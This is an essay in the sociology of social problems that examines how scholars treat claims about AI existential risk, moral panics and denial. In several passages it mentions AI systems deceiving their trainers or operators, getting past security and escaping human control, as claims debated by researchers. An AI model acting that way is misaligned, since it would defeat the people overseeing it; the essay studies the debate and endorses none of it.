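The missing children campaign is an awkward case for the controversy rule, since a claim can go undisputed either because people have tested it or because nobody has looked into it. The activists were the recognised experts of the day, so a sociologist who accepted whatever such experts agreed on would have accepted the figure of 50,000 kidnappings a year. Best found the error because he checked a figure that had gone largely unchallenged. Similarly, nobody in 1977 was disputing whether parents beat their children more often in 1955 than in 1930, because hardly anyone had tried to find out.

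An analyst can repair the rule by accepting a claim only when people with the means to find it false have checked it and come to agree. The IPCC's conclusion on human influence passes this test, and the activists' figure does not. But she is then relying on the quality of the evidence, as Best does, and the agreement is useful mainly as a sign of that quality. She also has to decide whose agreement counts. She can't prefer climatologists to think-tank staff without already having a view about who understands the climate. Demeritt discusses one attempt to answer the question of whose agreement counts, a theory of expertise that Collins himself developed with Robert Evans.

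Expert agreement also changes over time, so the analyst has to choose a date. A historian of the Weber affair who accepts what physicists agree on today will treat his supporters in 1970 as mistaken, and she may stop asking why the claim seemed reasonable. Collins stayed agnostic partly to avoid this. If she adopts the agreement of 1970 instead, she will have to accept some claims now known to be false. The uncertainty of the time is usually the better guide for studying how people argued, but to say whether the public overreacted, she needs the best evidence available now.

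Woolgar would call deference to experts another selective use of scepticism, and he would be right. But it is less arbitrary than the selections he and Pawluch criticised in 1985, because the analyst says in advance where she will defer and can give the reason that a physicist is better placed than she is to judge a physical question. That reason justifies deferring on whether the atmosphere is warming, but it is much weaker when the experts are themselves the claims-makers under study, as doctors were in the history of child abuse. If the analyst treats their agreement as settling the matter, she adopts the conclusion of the people whose success she set out to explain.

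### "Politically useless"

Some sociologists object to agnosticism on political grounds instead. Dello Buono (2018), a former president of the Society for the Study of Social Problems, accuses constructionists of treating exploitation as a matter of perception while real people struggle under capitalism. He wants to replace their "docile and politically useless attitude of detached reflexivity" with an insurgent one that "presupposes the necessity of structural change". He says constructionists have no good answer when activists ask "so what?"

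The word "presupposes" is a problem for Dello Buono's proposal. A sociologist who has decided before she starts that capitalism is to blame will not learn anything from a case in which it isn't. Puddephatt objects that Dello Buono rules out reformist and mainstream politics by definition and so never has to listen to people who hold such views. Best remarks that conservatives, feminists or religious fundamentalists could call for a move beyond constructionism in the same way, each with their own idea of what is objectively real.

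Woolgar answers more boldly that conventional sociology has abjectly failed to solve any of the world's great problems so far, and that agnosticism is more radical than ordinary politics because it leads people to question the choices on offer. The first point is a fair reply to anyone who promises results, but it gives no reason to expect better results from agnostics. The Republican strategists also advised their candidates to question the choices on offer, so whether doing so helps depends on the question and on the evidence already available.

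Burningham and Cooper are more modest. They describe one kind of constructionist who makes no open political claims but whose analysis others can use for criticism, and another who openly takes a political or environmental stand. A reconstruction of how a strategy paper became a candidate's talking points is work of the first kind, and a campaigner for emission cuts would find some use for it.

Puddephatt thinks that constructionists may make claims of their own and even propose solutions, provided they take account of every party's view. He applies this to pharmaceutical companies' warning that lifting patents on covid-19 vaccines would endanger production and safety. He writes that the companies' hope of keeping their monopoly clearly influenced this position, at least partly. Nobody disputes that the companies profit from patents, but the two sides would dispute whether profit shaped the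 warning, so by his own rule he should have suspended judgement or produced the evidence.

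## Three studies of AI risk talk and what each takes as fact

Researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control and destroy humanity or leave it permanently powerless, a possibility they call existential risk. They disagree much less about whether people already do harm with AI, for instance when police use it against vulnerable groups. An analyst who followed the controversy rule would suspend judgement on the first question and accept, at least in outline, that the present harm is real. Scholars who study talk about the dangers of AI often make a similar distinction, but seldom because of how much researchers disagree.

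The three studies come from research on expertise, technology assessment and policy narratives. None of the scholars promised to avoid making claims about AI itself, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking the strict rule. The audit questions still show how much each conclusion depends on a judgement about AI and what support the scholars offer for it.

### Famous outsiders

Between 2014 and 2018, several famous intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, warned that AI might end humanity. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) set out these warnings in chronological order and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts" because they had earned their authority in one field and were using it in another. Galanos found that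 they had shaped the public view of AI as an existential threat, while AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking and that researchers study the networks among the famous speakers and the origins of the new institutes for future risks.

Galanos treats the warnings as claims but takes other things as fact, including a resurgence of AI after 2010, the order of events and the absence of specialists. Galanos also presents as fact a personal judgement that the speakers' knowledge of AI "remains questionable". A strict constructionist could report only that some AI researchers doubted whether Hawking knew enough about the subject.

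There is a respectable case for judging that Hawking was not an AI specialist. Collins and Evans developed their theory of expertise partly so that analysts could say who is qualified to speak on a technical question, and an analyst can do this without deciding whether Hawking was right. Galanos has since made the judgement more specific, writing that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge", a claim that a critic could check. It is less clear that programming was the knowledge they needed. Predicting what would happen if companies built machines more capable than people also requires thinking about economics, politics and war, and few programmers are experts in those.

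Some of the speakers were insiders even in 2014. Hawking published one of his best-known warnings in the *Independent* that May with three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written the standard textbook on AI. An analyst who classifies each warning by its most famous author would count this one as an outsider's.

The claim about policy is harder to support than the chronology. Galanos acknowledges that the technology advanced, and so avoids the constancy assumption. But the same advances could have drawn the attention of celebrities and civil servants independently, so the warnings could have come before the policy documents without causing them. Documents that name the speakers are better evidence. For example, the chair of a session on AI at the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights cited "the late Stephen Hawking" in the opening remarks.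 Even so, the committee might well have held the session without his influence.

If Hawking turned out to have been a gifted programmer, the chronology would still be accurate, but the recommendation to consult AI experts would be much weaker. That recommendation also depends on the assumption that the experts would say something different from the celebrities.

### When insiders began to warn

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center labels each signatory either an "AI Scientist" or one of the "Other Notable Figures". The first group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, as well as Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is in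 the second group with Bill Gates. Galanos had used the distinction between specialists and celebrities to criticise warnings about AI, and the Center was now using it to show that many specialists supported them.

Galanos's article is therefore best read as a history of 2014–2018. Its description of the speakers may be fair for those years, but it does not fit Hinton. Galanos discussed Hinton in a 2024 lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, given in Edinburgh, Birmingham and Copenhagen. In it, Galanos uses the social construction of technology, an approach that Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed in the 1980s. It examines how different groups interpret the same technology and how one interpretation comes to be accepted. The groups in the lecture range from "singularitarians", who expect machines to surpass people, to "job-displacementarians", who expect machines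 to take people's work. Galanos thus presents the fear of job loss as one more interpretation of AI, which is more even-handed than treating it as the real problem that the fear of machines surpassing people obscures.

The lecture also describes a division among AI specialists. Researchers in symbolic AI, who program computers with explicit rules, remembered the "AI winters", periods when funders withdrew after researchers had promised too much. They often criticised talk of existential risk and dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. Neural network researchers had avoided the label "AI" for years. Galanos argues that Hinton helped to make neural networks synonymous with AI by returning to the label and commenting on existential risk in the media.

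This argument is about the effects of Hinton's warnings, and it could be right whether or not the warnings are. Saying that he issued them to win the old quarrel would be a different claim. Hinton said in 2023 that he had come to think dangerous systems were much closer than he had believed, and an analyst who attributed the warnings to rivalry instead would need evidence about his motives. Woolgar's criticism of sociologists who treat scientists' interests as plain facts applies here too.

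Galanos's own interviews make it harder to use specialists as a standard for judging everyone else. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, most of them during 2017–2019. They acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it. They complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than they could deliver, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get money. If specialists can't agree on what AI is, an analyst who says that somebody lacks knowledge of it is taking a side in their disagreement, unless the analyst specifies the kind of AI.

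The disagreement over expertise is now among AI researchers themselves. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a survey that a team at University College London put to more than 4,000 AI researchers. Her subtitle gives the result, "Our survey suggests not". She also points out that many of the people issuing warnings research and build AI systems themselves. Critics of the warnings can no longer say that the experts are absent, but they can say that the famous experts are unrepresentative. An analyst can report both the signatures and the survey without ruling on the danger. To argue that the survey should count for more, the analyst would have to explain why a majority of AI researchers is likely to know more about this question than Hinton and Bengio, when that majority may include many people who have never worked on the most capable systems.

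### Eighty-one papers and the test of plausibility

In October 2024 the European Commission chose Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. This was roughly what Galanos had recommended, since few people know more about neural networks than he does. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the appointment as a sign that the narrative of catastrophic AI is gaining influence over policy. They ask whether the arguments for existential risk are any good and what the people who make them take for granted, but they don't question Bengio's competence.

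The three researchers searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024. They chose these databases because they expected the strict inclusion standards to guarantee careful reasoning. The search returned 233 entries, and 81 papers remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on existential risk. At least two of the researchers read each paper. They examined how each paper defined AI and its dangers, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

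They criticised many writers for measuring AI against human beings and inferring general ability from success at games and benchmark tests. Others defined dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience, without showing how software would acquire either. Writers moved from AI to artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people in all areas, and left the term vague. Writers also made many numerical predictions. One put a 5 percent probability on general AI arriving within a few years, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none discussed where the chips, money and data centres would come from, or who would own them.

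Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. They take the phrase from David Brock, who used it for "problems that it would be nice to have".

They accept that nobody can now prove or disprove a claim about a future loss of control, and hold that one can only judge it more or less plausible. They consider a scenario more plausible when its author starts from strong premises and ties them to present facts such as the supply of chips. This standard is sensible, and they state it openly, but they do not say how plausible a scenario has to be before a government should prepare for it. That threshold must also depend on how bad the scenario would be.

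Bareis and colleagues also use "plausible" in two ways. Their evidence concerns how well 81 papers support their own conclusions, while their verdict concerns what policymakers should expect to happen. The finding about the papers doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, and readers can check it because Bareis and colleagues have published their list of papers. The advice to policymakers needs evidence about AI itself, which the 81 papers provide only indirectly.

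Bareis and colleagues' description of their sample weakens that evidence further. They note that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, and that critics of existential risk seem to publish outside the two databases. If critics publish elsewhere, the best arguments on the other side may be there too. The search also ended in September 2024, so the result could not reflect evidence from later AI systems.

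### Whether rival concerns face the same test

In one respect Bareis and colleagues are more even-handed than their tone suggests, because they criticise a reassuring estimate as well as frightening ones. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini think that a certain kind of AI system could bring the probability of catastrophe down to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures have an unearned aura of objectivity.

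They do not apply the test to concerns about the present. They mention the market power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on private infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups, and they cite writers who have described these harms. But they did not collect 81 papers on surveillance or monopoly and check whether the writers define their terms, generalise from a few cases or stand to gain from attention. Their checklist for policymakers includes a question about this kind of interest, which could also be put to critics of the technology industry, since they too sell books and compete for grants.

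Someone who criticizes 81 papers on one danger does not normally have to review another danger as well. The omission matters here because Bareis and colleagues draw a comparative conclusion, that attention should shift from hypothetical catastrophes to the present conditions of AI. They could show that the papers on existential risk are poor by examining only those papers, but to show that attention should shift, they also needed to examine what it would shift to.

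Bareis and colleagues also treat sceptics more gently. They quote with approval the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that AI cannot keep improving at an accelerating rate because hardware is improving more slowly and research is becoming less productive. Thorstad points to trends that anyone can examine, so they have grounds for preferring him to writers who simply announce that machines will wake up. But he also predicts that any route to better AI will "eventually" run into physical limits, which would rule out catastrophe only if AI reached those limits before it became dangerous. Bareis and colleagues ask the other writers to supply this kind of missing step, but they do not ask Thorstad.

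Their case for shifting attention also includes a factual claim, that resources spent on one future are inevitably taken from other futures or from present problems. This is true of a fixed budget, but public concern may not work like one. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that talk of existential risk does not distract from AI's immediate harms. The finding doesn't cover how regulators spend their time, but it does show that distraction should be tested, not assumed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues studied the sceptics' side of the debate in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, as Bareis and colleagues studied the other. A reader who wants to compare the two sides needs both kinds of study.

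### Three camps and one vocabulary

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three camps, using one text to represent each, and give critics of present harms the same scrutiny as the other two. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who warn of existential risk. MIRI is an American organisation that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who concentrate on bias, surveillance and exploited labour.

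Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR on four points: what future the writers imagine, how they see the present social order, what role they give science, and how much power they think people have to change course. The texts differ on most of these. MIRI wants survival and a global "off switch", Andreessen wants growth and free markets, and DAIR wants research that is accountable to marginalised communities, with the right to refuse to build a system at all. But Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three, arguing that each camp presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy.

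Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three outlooks "sociotechnical imaginaries". Sheila Jasanoff, who developed the term, defines these as collectively held and publicly performed "visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. Using one term for all three camps is fairer than describing one camp's beliefs as stories and another's as findings. The term doesn't mean that a belief is false, though readers may take it that way, as they do with "constructed". It fits MIRI less well than the others, since MIRI's outlook centers on extinction, which is not a desirable future.

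The finding of determinism also depends on using the word broadly. MIRI's writers say that superhuman AI will kill people if nobody stops its development, and they want governments to stop it. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is not a determinist. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI leaves a narrow opening for action and that DAIR puts its hopes in community resistance. The texts perhaps share overconfidence that there is only one way out, rather than determinism. One text per camp is also a small sample. DAIR's statement describes how its members do research, and many critical scholars might not recognise their views in it.

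In his manifesto, Andreessen treats fears of existential risk as an obstacle to progress, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the current administration as moving towards his side. Bareis and colleagues therefore seem to have got it backwards when they write that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. They present this political context as plain fact.

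Oldenburg and Papyshev are more cautious about influence. They believe that deterministic ideas have entered policy in Europe, the United States, China and elsewhere, but say they don't know how, and suggest that other researchers interview the people involved. Galanos tried to answer this question by tracing particular statements into particular documents.

### Whether the remedy stands outside the stories

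After treating the three camps alike, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend their own approach, which they call pragmatic governance. Governments would collect and publish cases in which AI caused harm, give victims ways to complain and obtain redress, and test policies on a small scale before extending them. The guiding principle is to judge by observed outcomes instead of "speculative scenarios".

This recommendation departs from the even-handed comparison, because the camps disagree about whether observed outcomes are a safe guide. Critical scholars already document present harms and would find much to like in it. MIRI's central argument is that the decisive failure may come without a useful warning and leave nobody able to correct it, and someone who accepts that argument has no reason to wait for outcomes. Oldenburg and Papyshev aren't being inconsistent, since they never claimed to be neutral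 between the camps and say at the start that they will argue against "speculative dogmatism". But the recommendation needs support that their comparison of the texts can't provide.

They know this and try to supply it. They reply to the objection that pragmatists would treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test, and they point to American nuclear regulators, who revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They admit that the comparison has a weak point, since a nuclear industry can learn from an accident, whereas an AI catastrophe might be final. They answer that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible, but they leave others to decide whether the analogy holds, even though their whole recommendation depends on it.

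Nuclear regulators estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened, and they can do so with some confidence because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for machines that seize power, so Bareis and colleagues are right to distrust precise figures there. Yet nuclear regulators would be negligent if they refused to consider accidents that had not yet occurred, and Oldenburg and Papyshev praise them partly for considering them.

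One could also ask Oldenburg and Papyshev's questions of their own proposal. They picture a society in which officials learn from evidence, the public deliberates in open forums, and the common good gradually becomes clear. This vision of a desirable future fits Jasanoff's definition better than MIRI's does. They might reply that theirs is the only one of the four that allows for being wrong. That would be a good reason to prefer it, provided people can still correct mistakes after noticing them.

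### Observed harms and predicted harms

Bareis and colleagues, like Oldenburg and Papyshev, describe future harms as narratives and present harms as facts. Oldenburg and Papyshev do this even when discussing Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems. They divide its concerns into "speculative future threats", such as models that deceive people, and "empirically observable harms", such as the misuse of surveillance. Galanos's lecture also describes future harms as narratives, but it treats the fear of losing one's job as an interpretation too. The editors of the journal *Nature* made the same distinction between future and present harms in a June 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk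 in Cambridge, criticised them for it, choosing *Nature* partly because of its influence on science policy.

The best defence of the line is that people can observe present harms. If a reporter writes that police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty face match, others can look for the man, the match and the arrest record. They may find that the story is wrong, and if it is right they can count similar cases. Nobody can inspect a takeover that has not happened. A sociologist who accepts the arrest as fact and calls the takeover a prediction is therefore responding to a real difference in evidence, which is a better reason than anyone had for assuming that marijuana's nature had stayed constant. The controversy rule also supports her. Those who fear extinction seldom deny that faulty face matches happen, so she may accept that they do.

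The defence works for particular events, but less well for the full range of things people call present harms. "Monopolisation" is a judgement about a market, and "the policing of vulnerable groups" by AI raises the question of how the police treated those groups before. Such claims may well be true, but someone has to establish them, as Joel Best had to establish how many children strangers had abducted. Some are also predictions, such as the warning from DAIR's writers that AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist.

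Predictions of catastrophe rest partly on things that people can observe now. MIRI's writers say that leading AI companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals, and anyone can check this against what the companies publish. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat deception as both a speculative threat and an existing problem. They list model deception as speculative in the case of Britain, but a paragraph later they criticize American regulators for neglecting the unpredictability of AI systems, and their examples include "deceptive behavior during training". Researchers can record a system misleading its trainers in an experiment, but the claim that a later system could mislead everybody for long enough to do lasting damage is an inference.

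An analyst would do better to separate observation from inference within each claim than to sort claims by whether they concern the present or the future.

| Claim | What people can check now | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of AI harms vulnerable groups | Wrongful stops and arrests that followed a faulty match | How much of the harm the police would have done without AI |
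| A few companies have monopolised AI | Who owns the data centres and sells the models | Whether new competitors could enter the market, and who loses if they can't |
| AI will entrench inequality | Who profits from current systems and who does badly paid work on them | Whether the pattern will last |
| AI systems will deceive the people in charge of them | Deception in tests and during training | Whether it would go unnoticed outside the laboratory |
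| AI will escape human control | The abilities of current systems and the stated aims of the companies | How fast abilities will grow, and whether safeguards will keep up |

The only remaining reason to treat the bottom rows differently from the top ones is that they require longer chains of inference. That justifies more caution about the conclusions, but not leaving them out.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts the two kinds of danger on the same scale. It asked experts to rate how likely each of 24 risks was to lead to catastrophic harm. Even assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic measures against them, the experts put the likelihood above 10 percent for dangerous capabilities, for inequality and unemployment, and for the centralisation of power. These are opinions about the future of inequality as well as of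 rogue machines, and Bareis and colleagues would warn against trusting the percentages. Someone who wants governments to deal with inequality first because it is already here still has to say how much worse it is likely to get and why that matters more than the other dangers.

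## Calling AI fears a panic, or calling doubts denial

Some writers avoid comparing the dangers by calling the fear of AI a panic. The word describes how people behave, but it also implies that their fear is exaggerated. Sociologists would not say that passengers screaming and pushing on a sinking ship were in a moral panic, because the danger is real.

Stanley Cohen, a sociologist working in Britain, made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of the alarm over mods and rockers, two youth groups who had fought at English seaside resorts. In their 1994 book *Moral Panics*, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria: concern about something, hostility towards those blamed for it, broad agreement that the threat is serious, a quick rise and fall in concern, and concern out of proportion to the danger. A strict constructionist could check the first four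 by reading polls, newspapers and speeches, but an analyst cannot judge disproportion without knowing something about the threat.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested four signs of disproportion, and each requires a different piece of knowledge.

| Sign of disproportion | What the analyst must know | The case of extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants cite grossly exaggerated figures | Roughly what the true figure is | Nobody can count an event that has not happened |
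| The threat does not exist | That people have looked for it properly and found nothing | Nobody can inspect systems that nobody has built |
| People attend far more to this threat than to another at least as serious | The size of both threats | The other threat needs an estimate too |
| Attention rises steeply although the threat has not grown | That the threat stayed about the same | Measures of AI capability would bear on this |

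Best's count of kidnappings is a good example of the first sign, and the British inquiry into satanic abuse is a good example of the second. The fourth sign depends on the constancy assumption.

### Waddington's objection

The British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington made the standard criticism of the concept of moral panic in 1986. *Policing the Crisis* (1978), by Stuart Hall and his colleagues, had described British alarm over mugging in the early 1970s as a moral panic, and argued from crime statistics that violent robbery had not been growing unusually fast. Waddington replied that it had still been growing, and that Hall and his colleagues had no way of judging how much concern a growing crime deserved. He thought the term was more useful for polemic than for analysis.

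To meet Waddington's objection, an analyst must measure the threat and also have a standard for how strongly people should react to a threat of that size. Two people who agree that strangers kidnap 200 children a year may still disagree about putting missing children's photographs on milk cartons. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that analysts could often measure a threat well enough, and Best's case supports them, because a figure a hundred times too high is an exaggeration by any reasonable standard. But Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that comparing the reaction with the threat works badly for dangers such as nuclear accidents and climate change, where people dispute the size of the threat itself. The possibility of an AI catastrophe raises the same difficulty.

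### A technopanic without an estimate

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the idea to the AI warnings of 2023. Weiss-Blatt is an expert on technology journalism, and Thierer and Barkley work on technology policy at two American institutes, R Street and Abundance. The three define technopanics as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to media or technologies. That definition doesn't require the response to be disproportionate, so it would also cover a justified one, such as an intense response to leaded petrol. But they clearly mean disproportion too, because they accuse the alarmists of "threat inflation", and a threat can only be inflated relative to its true size.

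They list some "telltale signs" of the panic mentality in a piece of writing: quasi-religious language about godlike powers or the end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator* followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machines, calls for sweeping regulation, and a tendency to ignore what that regulation would cost. These are all features of the writing, and a warning about a real danger could show every one of them. A chemist who wanted a worldwide ban on leaded petrol, for example, would have been calling for sweeping regulation with good reason.

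Some of the passages that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as extreme rhetoric are quite calm. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangers from technology, wrote that if a superintelligence did drive humanity extinct, it would probably be because it "turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones. These are claims about causes, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues do not say what is wrong with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is easier to criticise, because he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But Yudkowsky believes that such a data centre could kill everyone, and the airstrike is out of proportion only if he is wrong about that.

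The polls Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite do show that concern grew. In 2015, 44 percent of the people Monmouth University surveyed were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and in 2023, 56 percent were. This would be a sign of disproportion if the threat had not changed, but Weiss-Blatt and colleagues themselves write that language models had "dramatically improved" by 2022. They also expect the hysteria to calm down, and reproduce a graph in which fear declines as people get used to a technology. But a decline in fear would not show that the danger was exaggerated, because people get used to real dangers too.

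They come close to measuring the threat in two places. First, they suggest that doomsday talk may do more damage than "the real probability of an AI overlord", but they do not say what that probability is. Second, they recall Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end within the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. The world survived without such a government, and they infer that people are much more likely to manage AI, which is not a weapon. They then deny that they are comparing the two risks, since a comparison would be "inaccurate and unhelpful", but their inference has no basis without one.

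Their argument from history is more promising. They point out that electricity caused a panic when it was new and that people soon came to value it. If most alarms over new technologies have turned out to be excessive, that is some reason to expect the same of the alarm over AI. But a fair list of past alarms would have to include asbestos as well as electricity.

Part of their thesis doesn't require an estimate of the threat. Frightening language may crowd out careful discussion whether or not the danger is real, and they are right that governments have done great harm out of fear, as when the United States interned Japanese people during the Second World War. But their advice that policymakers act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones" is good only if the hypothetical harms are small or unlikely, or if nothing useful can be done about them in advance.

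### "Clearly exaggerated"

*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), an academic article on jobs, education and ethics, defines moral panic as a pattern of talk marked by "disproportionate threat construction and volatile amplification". The article therefore needs to show that the threat is smaller than people claim, but on human extinction it says only that such fears are "clearly exaggerated". That sentence ends with citations to three works, one of them by Tegmark, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list among the alarmists. The citations presumably support the rest of the sentence, which is about how these fears draw attention to wider problems.

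They do much better on jobs, where they offer evidence that a critic can dispute. They cite randomised and field studies in which AI raised productivity on routine, well-specified tasks, with the largest gains for less experienced workers, and international assessments in which AI is expected to change jobs more often than eliminate them. They conclude that the evidence does not support "a narrative of inevitable widespread redundancy" or justify complacency. A critic might object that experiments published in 2023 are weak evidence about later systems.

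That evidence is only about work, but in their conclusion they call "extinction talk" a moral-panic framing, along with predictions of mass redundancy and the end of the university. Studies of how fast people write reports with AI cannot show that the fear of extinction is exaggerated.

A table in the article suggests a different test. Its "moral panic" side lists concerns such as biased facial recognition and automated checkouts that replace cashiers, and its "challenge" side lists much the same concerns with remedies attached, such as fairer algorithms and retraining. By this test, anyone who names a problem without offering a solution is taking part in a panic. Yet *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* itself cites measurements showing that facial analysis makes more errors on darker-skinned women. That concern was justified before anyone had a remedy, and a threat with no known remedy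 is, if anything, more worrying.

### Doubt as denial

People who fear AI have similar labels for those who do not. Tegmark called one of his 2023 essays "The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us with AI", after a film in which politicians and television presenters refuse to take an approaching comet seriously and it destroys life on Earth. The title therefore assumes that the danger from AI is real, which is what Tegmark and his critics are arguing about.

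Researchers can also treat doubt as something to diagnose. In 2023 Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that people will not be able to control superintelligent AI, published a survey of what they call AI risk skepticism. They compared it with other kinds of scepticism about science and sorted the doubts by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes that the doubts are mistaken. Swoboda and colleagues, who borrow the term, instead set out the sceptics' arguments as premises and conclusions and ask whether the premises are true.

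A critic can also explain doubts about AI risk by pointing to the doubters' financial interests. Nick Clegg played down speculative predictions about AI when he was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI systems, and Marc Andreessen, another doubter, invests in technology companies. But anyone who says that these interests explain their doubts is assuming that the state of the evidence doesn't, and in effect that an unbiased person would see the risk.

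People usually reserve "denial" for the rejection of well-established facts. Those who speak of climate denial can point to Oreskes's review of 928 abstracts, but nobody has shown comparable agreement about extinction by AI, and the University College London survey suggests that most AI researchers are not very worried. "Complacency" is easier to defend because it can describe how people act instead of what they believe. A company that released a powerful system without testing it would be complacent even if the system turned out to be harmless, and a journalist who prints a frightening number without checking it is careless even if the number is right.

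### Where LeCun and Yampolskiy part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, describe the dispute without diagnosing panic or denial. They had language models analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many about science and technology. The models broke each guest's opinions on AI into conclusions and premises, and classified the premises as current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On average, about 40 percent of the roots in a pair concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and 11 percent values.

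One pair was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In the models' summary, LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards, that people can use well-behaved systems against rogue ones, and that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy argued that systems will keep modifying themselves, that nobody can verify such software with complete certainty, and that humanity would get no second chance after an existential failure. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable. An analyst who calls Yampolskiy's fear a panic has to assume that LeCun is at least partly right, and one who calls LeCun's view denial has to assume that he is wrong.

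Koçak and colleagues state that they make no claims about why the speakers argue as they do, and their method could not support such claims. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one unstated premise, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. A method that assumes coherence will attribute reasons even to a terrified or evasive speaker. The results therefore show that the speakers gave reasons other people can examine, but they cannot rule out that someone on the podcast was panicking or in denial.

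Some accusations sound like a diagnosis but are about those reasons. Andreessen told Fridman, again in the models' summary, that arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable and amount to religious speculation. That is harsher than calling Yudkowsky frightened, but more useful because he can answer it. He describes a critical moment at which a system becomes able to deceive its operators or get past their security, and researchers can test systems for those abilities.

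### The genetic fallacy and its limit

Explaining how somebody came to hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" refers to origins. Suppose the shopkeeper who complained about drunks in the square is trying to sell her shop and wants the area to look respectable. Her motive is a good reason for the council to send somebody to look, but they cannot conclude from it whether there are drunks in the square.

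Much of *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* is about motives. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the phrase "The paranoia is the marketing" to explain why companies warn about their own products. They point out that the *New York Times* published a profile of the AI company Anthropic, describing its employees' fears of doom, on the day Anthropic launched a new chatbot. They report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to prevent AI from going rogue. All of this could be true even if AI were extremely dangerous, just as cancer is dangerous even though many cancer researchers depend on money from organisations that warn people about it.

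Readers could turn the same argument on the critics. Thierer and Barkley work for policy institutes, and their paper recommends "innovation-friendly policy". On the other side, Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the study of sceptical arguments, works for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment in AI. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had attracted the money, and that the rush to develop AI had then made people more worried. That conclusion suits Uuk's employer, but readers can check it by comparing the dates of the investments and the warnings.

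The origins of a belief do count in a narrower case, when the believer would have held it whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at twenty degrees is no guide to the weather, even if the temperature happens to be twenty. Discovering that it is stuck means that we need other evidence, not that the reading is wrong. Likewise, if a spokesman would call his company's product safe whatever the tests found, his assurance is worthless as evidence, and so is the warning of a campaigner who would call it deadly whatever the tests found.

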